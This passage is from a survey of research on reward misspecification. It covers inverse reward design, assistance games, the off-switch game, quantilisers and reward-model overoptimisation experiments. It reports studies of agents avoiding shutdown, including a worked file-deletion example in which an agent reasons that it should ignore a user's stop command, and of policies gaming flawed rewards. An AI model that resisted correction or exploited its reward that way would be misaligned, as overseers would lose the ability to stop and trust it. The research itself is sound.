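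The experiments used grid worlds where lava appeared only after training. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature that identified it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but one then registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot went to the real target, where the readings still matched. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still did well if the designer had fitted the reward to those measurements directly. It did much worse if the reward relied on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

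The method relies on the designer's testing rather than on the proxy itself. If the designer would overlook some harmful behaviour even in training, the robot wrongly takes that behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such systematic errors. The robot's prior must also include something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the same requirement and uses the same model of the designer. A risk-averse robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be the key to solving this.

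### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the evidence includes everything a person does while the system is in use. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. At each step both choose an action and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and sees what the human does.

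The robot's goal is always to obtain reward for the human. If it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee for itself.

A solution is an optimal pair of policies, one for each player, that together achieve the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding such a pair reduces to a decision problem for a single agent who cannot see θ, so the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the problem exponentially easier than a general cooperative game with private information, though still hard. The optimal pair is the best the two could do if they agreed on both policies before the human learned θ, which real users and machines do not do.

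In an optimal pair, the human may give up some immediate reward to teach the robot what she values. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.51. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is somewhere above one half and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this to mean that she values them almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the optimal pair, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

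The assumptions about people are therefore stronger than in inverse reward design. The person must know what they want, and the robot must correctly model how they act on it, including any attempt to teach the robot.

### Why an uncertain agent accepts correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether an agent would let a person stop it. The agent is considering an action worth U to the person, but is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

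A person who knows U and never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. The agent gains by waiting because the person's decision reveals whether U is positive. An off switch triggered at random would reveal nothing about U, so the agent would have no reason to preserve it.

Suppose that an agent wants to delete some old files. This is worth 10 if nobody needs them and −20 if somebody does. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e whatever the stakes, asking is better than acting at once as long as

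e < (expected harm) / (expected benefit + expected harm).

| Chance that somebody needs the files | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a person who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

As the agent becomes more confident, it gains less from asking and tolerates fewer mistakes. Once it is certain, it defers only to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general formula for an agent whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

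incentive to wait = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on U. The second is the agent's expected loss if the person overruled its best guess at random.

Sometimes an agent should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the inferring robot does worse if it misjudges how rational people are or which features matter to them.

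Designers could make the agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies, so that it waits more often. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the agent less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Private information can weaken the agent's incentive to defer even when the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent may then avoid shutdown in optimal play. For example, an agent that has seen evidence that its plan is good might bypass a person who lacks that evidence and would stop the plan. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less.

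Other results also depend on what the person and the agent know. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an agent facing a person of limited rationality keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, under conditions that include the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knowing what the person has observed.

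### The objection from full updating

The person's decision is the only source of information in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Critics of assistance games object more broadly that an agent that has learned everything it can about U from watching people gains nothing more from their corrections, so it acts on its final estimate. An agent that foresees this may resist being shut down now so that it can finish learning and act later.

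In the file example, suppose the agent has watched its user for months and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that somebody needs the files. The user tells it to stop, and the agent believes that users give the wrong answer 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the command raises the probability of harm to only 4.7%. Deleting the files still has an expected value of 8.6, so the agent prefers to ignore the command.

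Defenders reply that if the agent's prior and its model of the user are correct, it is right to continue, because it expects to serve the user better that way. On their view, the problem is a wrong prior or a wrong model, which can mislead any method that infers intent.

That answers part of the objection, but people want an off switch largely for cases where the designers have made a mistake that nobody has noticed. Suppose the files are evidence in a lawsuit, and the agent's hypotheses cover only disk space and sentimental value. More observation might only make it more confident that the user made a mistake. Designing the agent to believe it can learn nothing more from people would not help, because it would then have no reason to defer to them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which programmers' errors in specifying the possible reward functions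 remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly.

Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off, so researchers would have time to improve their models of people while real systems remain uncertain. This is a reasonable defence of assistance games as a temporary measure, but it requires the models to improve fast enough to keep up with the agents. The objection seems decisive only against the stronger claim that uncertainty about U is enough to keep any agent correctable.

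### Assistance games in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny environments with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each incorrect change. Identifying one plan among 10⁴⁰⁰ requires about 1,300 bits of information if all are equally likely, but houses have a regular structure, so an assistant can infer much of a plan from a few of the person's actions.

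Training the assistant requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward predicted people badly and built too fast, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Models that only imitated people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and completed 26% in three minutes and 91% in twenty, compared with 95% for people at twenty minutes.

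The assistant trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, soon learned to build almost nothing, because an untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly. Even after tuning, it built only 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it build a little more, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could also give it a reason to stop the person from building.

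AssistanceZero instead separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search algorithm uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions, and the network learns from the results. Paired with the same simulated person as the PPO assistant, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

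Laidlaw and colleagues then used the best simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict a builder's actions, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
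| Also imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then in random order alone or with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. It also learned from corrections. After it built a wall too high and the participant removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

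This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals and with real people. But each participant received a blueprint and so knew exactly which goal to pursue, and the assistant had trained on similar houses. The study therefore did not test what happens when the prior excludes the true goal. It also did not include an assistant trained with RLHF, because judging single actions, such as a step to the left, would have been difficult.

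Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the approach to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. But it could still gain by fooling the judge, so the judge's score would be another proxy for U. For coding, hidden test cases could replace the judge and reward the assistant for fixing bugs that the user missed but the tests can detect.

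### Quantilisers

Besides inferring intent more accurately, designers can make optimisation safer by limiting how much the agent can exploit errors in that inference. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisers to do this. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser ranks the actions of a base policy by their score and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 10%, it behaves like a person on one of their better days, as measured by the proxy.

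The guarantee follows from a simple fact about probabilities. If the base policy takes action a with probability π0(a), the quantiliser takes it with probability at most π0(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which is never negative and which the proxy may ignore completely. Adding up over actions gives

E_quantiliser[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_π0[c].

If the base policy causes 0.01 points of harm on average, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes at most 1 point on average, and reaches that maximum only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. Taylor proved that no other policy with the same limit on probabilities achieves a higher proxy score. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because an answer can be selected only if it is among the n samples.

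A KL limit does not cap how much a policy can multiply the probability of an answer. In the earlier example with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.15 multiplied the probability of some answers by ten million. A quantiliser with q = 1% never multiplies a probability by more than 100, although its KL divergence can reach 4.6.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the bound into a guarantee about total performance. Suppose the true reward is the proxy minus a hidden harm that averages at most k under the base policy. The quantiliser's average true reward is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q. For example, let k = 0.01, and let the average proxy score be 5 for the top 10% of actions (q = 0.1), 6 for the top 1% (q = 0.01) and 6.5 for the top 0.1% (q = 0.001). The guaranteed values are 4.9, 5 and −3.5,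 so sampling from the top 1% gives the highest guarantee.

Quantilisation assumes that people's ordinary behaviour does little harm on average, including harm that nobody measures. It doesn't require a model of what people want, but the proxy must not leave out large benefits. Suppose the base policy includes a rare action with a hidden benefit and an equally rare action with an equally large hidden harm, so that the two cancel on average. If the proxy ranks the harmful action high and the beneficial one low, the quantiliser loses the benefit and makes the harm up to 1/q times as likely. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

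MIRI also acknowledges a weakness with repeated decisions. An agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by 2²⁰, or about a million. Quantilising complete plans would avoid this but requires a base policy for them.

Carey tested quantilisers that learned from recordings of people playing three games. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy measured only how far it leaned. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three games, and the quantilisers achieved a higher true reward each time. But compared with plain imitation, the quantilisers did substantially better only in the hopping task, with q = 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory's guarantee applied only to pinball, one of the two games where they did worse than imitation. Even there,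 the guarantee need not hold exactly, because a quantiliser trained on a limited number of recordings only approximates the ideal one.

### Repairing a stated reward with comparisons

A designer's reward may be mostly right and need only a few corrections. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, which keeps the stated reward and learns a correction g from human preferences:

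repaired reward = stated reward + g.

The method trains a policy on the current reward, asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, updates g and repeats. The comparisons therefore focus on whatever the latest policy has learned to exploit. In the traffic example, people would compare blocked on-ramps with ordinary driving.

A comparison that contradicts the stated reward does not show whether the preferred behaviour scored too low or the other one too high. The method favours the second explanation, because reward hacking usually results from rewarding some behaviour too highly. It also keeps g close to zero where the stated reward matches people's choices. Both biases weaken over time, so enough data can override them.

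For one variant, the researchers proved that the total regret over T rounds grows roughly like d√T, where d is the number of features, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Like the theorem by Zhu and colleagues, the proof assumes known features and Bradley–Terry choices, and one of its constants grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. The variant must also search for the most informative pair of policies to compare, which is impractical in complex environments.

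The tested version skips that search, so the regret bound does not cover it. A second theorem guarantees that once this version's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But that theorem assumes that people never err and that they judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible. The experiments used noisy choices based on total reward, so they met neither assumption.

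The tests used four of the environments in which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tried their penalties: traffic, the pandemic, insulin and tomatoes. All the comparisons came from the true reward, with random noise, so they contained no systematic errors of judgement. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in every environment. After the second update, the method did much better in three environments than every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and optimising the stated reward with a penalty. In traffic, it matched learning from scratch. The results held even when the reference policy was random. In the insulin task, however, continuing to optimise the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

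The method assumes that the stated reward is a useful starting point and that people recognise its failures when they see them. If the designer and the judges share a blind spot, the method treats their agreement as evidence that the stated reward is correct and does not correct the mistake.

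## Experiments that use a stand-in for the true reward

Researchers have to find out by experiment how quickly a real reward model goes wrong under optimisation, and the most obvious experiment is expensive. It requires many new human judgements of the policy's answers at every stage of training, because the differences between stages are small. Most studies therefore use another model in place of the human judges.

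### Gold reward models

A gold reward model is a large reward model that plays the part of the true reward. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The base policy writes pairs of answers to each prompt, and the gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
2. A smaller reward model learns to predict these choices. Its score is the learned reward, r̂.
3. A policy optimises r̂, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling.
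4. The gold model scores the policy's answers at each level of optimisation.

This makes the whole curve of true reward easy to measure. But the design excludes judgement error, so any gap between the learned and gold scores is estimation error, a distance between two models. In the made-up case from the first section, judges overrated a confident but wrong answer. A gold model that reproduced their scores exactly would record a gain of 0.32 for the trained policy, although U falls by 0.16. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which made the design standard, names this as its main limitation.

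A gold model can also fail as a standard, as the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared experiments did under strong optimisation.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues as the gold model. Their learned rewards had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 90,000 comparisons, with another 10,000 held out for testing. In each comparison, the answer labelled as better was the one the gold model scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

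They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves more like a distance. With the base policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, the base policy's level, at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at e times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

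Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory, and the one for reinforcement learning fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10).

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to reduce it through over-optimisation. A KL budget that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the gold score was plotted against the learned score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

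Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so a larger reward model helped mainly by delaying the fall in true reward. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times brought none.

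A KL penalty raised the learned score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The gold score would keep rising if the reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of the true reward, according to the theory of light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues suspect that it falls because optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for instance, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers long after extra length has stopped helping.

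One remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model along the way. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance d/k with the same α and β. Adding up k copies of the reinforcement-learning formula gives

gold score = d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, which must break down for very short rounds. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same general pattern, in which retraining on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

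### Stronger agents and larger policies

Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the agent becomes more capable while the proxy stays the same. They wrote nine flawed proxies by hand for four simulated tasks: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They also wrote the true reward by hand. They varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and in some tasks also the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

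In five of the nine cases, stronger agents got a lower true reward. In four of these, the reward dropped suddenly at a network size where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. When the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge a car into motorway traffic by slowing the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to block the ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the task. Such changes were hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

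More capable agents did not always do worse on the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally survived longer and so also earned more points in the actual game. Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often such failures occur.

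Gao and colleagues found no such effect with learned rewards. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold score was nearly the same. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was strong enough to deliberately search for weaknesses in the reward model.

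### How much a larger set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let K be the KL budget, the largest divergence from the base policy that the developers allow, and M the number of comparisons. The highest gain in true reward that can be achieved then grows roughly like

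√(min{K, log M}).

The smaller of the KL budget, K, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons, limits how much optimisation can improve the policy. If K is below log M, the policy may not move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Optimising beyond log M gains nothing more from the data and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward, so the KL budget should grow with log M.

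The law comes from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developers compare M pairs without knowing the prompt or the rewards. The policy then uses the results to pick a relevant answer. Its average gain over a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most

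σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice, once through K and once through M. The bound through K reuses the derivation of the exact solution in the first section, where J(π) could never exceed λ log Z. It follows that the average of any reward under a policy is at most

λ·KL(π ‖ π0) + λ·log E_π0[exp(reward/λ)].

The base policy chooses its answer independently of the rewards, so the answer's reward, measured from μ, is a normal variable, and the second term is σ²/(2λ). The gain is therefore at most λK + σ²/(2λ) for every positive λ. This bound is smallest at λ = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K).

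The bound through M starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so picking one gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can at best pick the best of them. The next step is to bound the expected maximum of m normal variables. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the maximum is at most the sum of the m individual exponentials. Taking averages and logarithms shows that the expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most (log m)/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log m). Replacing m with 1 + 2pM gives the bound through M, where the extra 1 covers the option of picking an answer that nobody has compared. Both bounds hold at once, so the smaller one is the ceiling. Noise in the labels does not affect the argument.

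Aouad and colleagues also show that the upper bound is nearly attainable. If the developers compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, they learn the order of the whole set, and the policy can pick the highest-ranked relevant answer it is allowed to move to. For fixed p and large K and M, this comes within a factor of √2 of the bound.

The logarithm makes extra data expensive. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the data-limited ceiling by a factor of

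√(log 100,000 / log 10,000) = √(5/4) ≈ 1.12,

or about 12%. The next tenfold increase adds just under 10%. Doubling the ceiling from where it stands at 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶. These figures use the simplified law without p. If only 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, the full bound rises by about 20% in the first step.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned rewards with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts that people had submitted to a public chatbot-comparison site, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They then optimised each learned reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. They did this both by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting the sampled answers by exp(r̂/λ), which approximates the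 exact solution with a KL penalty. For each learned reward, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any level of optimisation.

They fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to ten learned rewards at a time. For the reweighting method, the table gives R², the share of the variation that each choice of f explains. Best-of-n gave nearly the same figures.

| Learned reward | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
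|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, the predicted form accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation at every reward model size. With noisy labels, a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking, it accounts for about 95% to 96%. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It separates √log M from log M much less clearly, because over a range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons one is almost a straight-line function of the other. For the smallest reward model, the two fit about equally well. For the larger ones, the predicted form fits slightly but significantly better with exact labels. With noisy labels and the reweighting method, its small lead is not significant. Because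 the constant a is a free parameter, the fits test the shape of the curve, not the 12%.

Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to all 1,000 in the largest. The curve may therefore reflect more varied prompts as much as more comparisons. It is also a little odd that the law fits so well, given that the theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent. Reward models work only because similar answers have similar rewards, and the gold scores in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were visibly skewed. They did not train a policy or use human labels, and they list both as future work.

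### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit them all. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five learned rewards, trained on the same data with different random seeds. To imitate disagreement among human judges, they flipped 25% of the labels in some runs. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

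In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30% with exact labels and about 75% with noisy labels. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its models eliminated overoptimisation. Averaging their scores did not eliminate it when the labels were noisy, because one model that scores an answer far too high can raise the average.

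In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered the gold score considerably. Full ensembles take more computation than a single model, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output heads did about as well as three separate networks.

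Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained their reward models on existing datasets of human preferences and scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data. They also varied the seeds used in pretraining. For each model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, so that some pairs of reward models shared a pretrained network and others did not.

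All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed on optimised answers, especially when they came from different pretrained networks. Two models from different pretrained networks chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles that combined models from different pretrained networks therefore worked best. In one summarisation test with best-of-n sampling, the summaries they selected beat the base policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretrained network and 85.3% for single models.

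Some failures persisted in every ensemble. A chatbot trained for helpfulness came to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human data, whether preferred or rejected, had that format. Models trained to write high-quality summaries came to write summaries twice as long. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since summaries that make few claims are seldom wrong. All five ensemble members rewarded each of these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

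Eisenstein and colleagues also checked the results with a judge that had not been trained on the preference data, the language model PaLM 2. This check revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model had. Any gold model trained on the same data as the learned reward can share its errors, in which case the measured gap understates the real one.

Averaging, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved, removes only the errors that vary from one model to the next. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how little may be left to remove. If each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error has variance

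σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth only 1.67 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

The judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a fabricated answer 3 points, the answer may be worth 3, or it may be worth −1 and every judge may have scored it 4 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires an outside standard, such as a gold model, but that standard can also be wrong. If an experimenter subtracts the gold model's score from each judge's score, any error in the gold score appears in every difference and looks exactly like an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that a second standard would correct for this if its errors were independent of the first standard's. Two related language models are unlikely to have independent errors.

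In practice, using judges from different model families is not enough to keep reward and accuracy rising together. In a school mathematics experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four models from different developers, one of them the policy itself, judged the solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the average verdict kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

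### Training without a separate reward model

Overoptimisation also happens in direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model whose score the policy could exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 replaced the gold model, judging how often a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

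For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the best results often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. Of the three methods, IPO was the least prone to the decline. Correcting for the length of the summaries changed the curves but did not prevent the decline.

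Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. The training loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. The freed probability may go to answers that nobody has compared, and the policy can be badly wrong about these because it has never learned to rank them.

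More recent work suggests that the decline can be avoided. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that the scores several direct methods received from a gold model for summaries peaked after 30–40% of the data. A variant that reweights recorded answers to stand in for the policy's own (importance sampling) kept improving or stayed level in later passes, with a much lower KL divergence.

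### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but experiments have cast doubt on this practice. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared accuracy with the trained policy's regret in a synthetic setup and concluded that accuracy alone can be an inadequate guide.

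Part of the explanation is that accuracy ignores how training works. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to the spread of the scores, because a reward model that ranks every answer correctly but scores them almost alike gives the algorithm little to work with. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and prove that some errors help. In the simplest case they study, policy-gradient training changes an answer's logit (its score before the policy turns scores into probabilities) at the rate

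π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂).

The logits of common answers therefore change faster than those of rare ones. Suppose that a policy gives a poor answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.26. Training on the true rewards at first raises the mediocre answer's logit 16 times as fast as the excellent answer's, and the policy may then give mostly mediocre answers for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer 0 would be less accurate, but training on it would raise only the excellent answer's logit.

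Shang and colleagues also prove that, for a limited training time, errors on answers the initial policy rarely gives hardly matter. How rare those answers must be depends on the training time, with the allowed probability shrinking exponentially as that time grows. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier example in which a fabricated answer with a 1% probability ruined the result. In tests with several families of language models, accuracy measures that accounted for the harm of each error usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

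How well a reward model's accuracy predicts performance also depends on how the model is used. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted performance in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy descended from the same base model. This difference is plausible because best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers that the base policy writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy far away from those answers.

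*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that scored almost the same on three benchmarks (74.1 and 74.7, 87.9 and 88.5, 65.2 and 65.1). The learned reward rose steadily during reinforcement learning with either model, but the policy trained on the second collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following.

The largest recent comparison concerns generative reward models, which are language models that write out their verdict on two answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes for short stories. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's choices, half to give only a verdict and half to reason in writing first. They used these smaller judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, through a form of DPO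 that keeps generating new story pairs.

The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet the gold judge rated the policies they trained as worse in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the better policy wins about two comparisons in three. Even between versions of one reasoning judge, the less accurate version could train the better policy. The version from 250 training steps agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time and trained a better policy than the version from 300 steps, which agreed 82.3% of the time.

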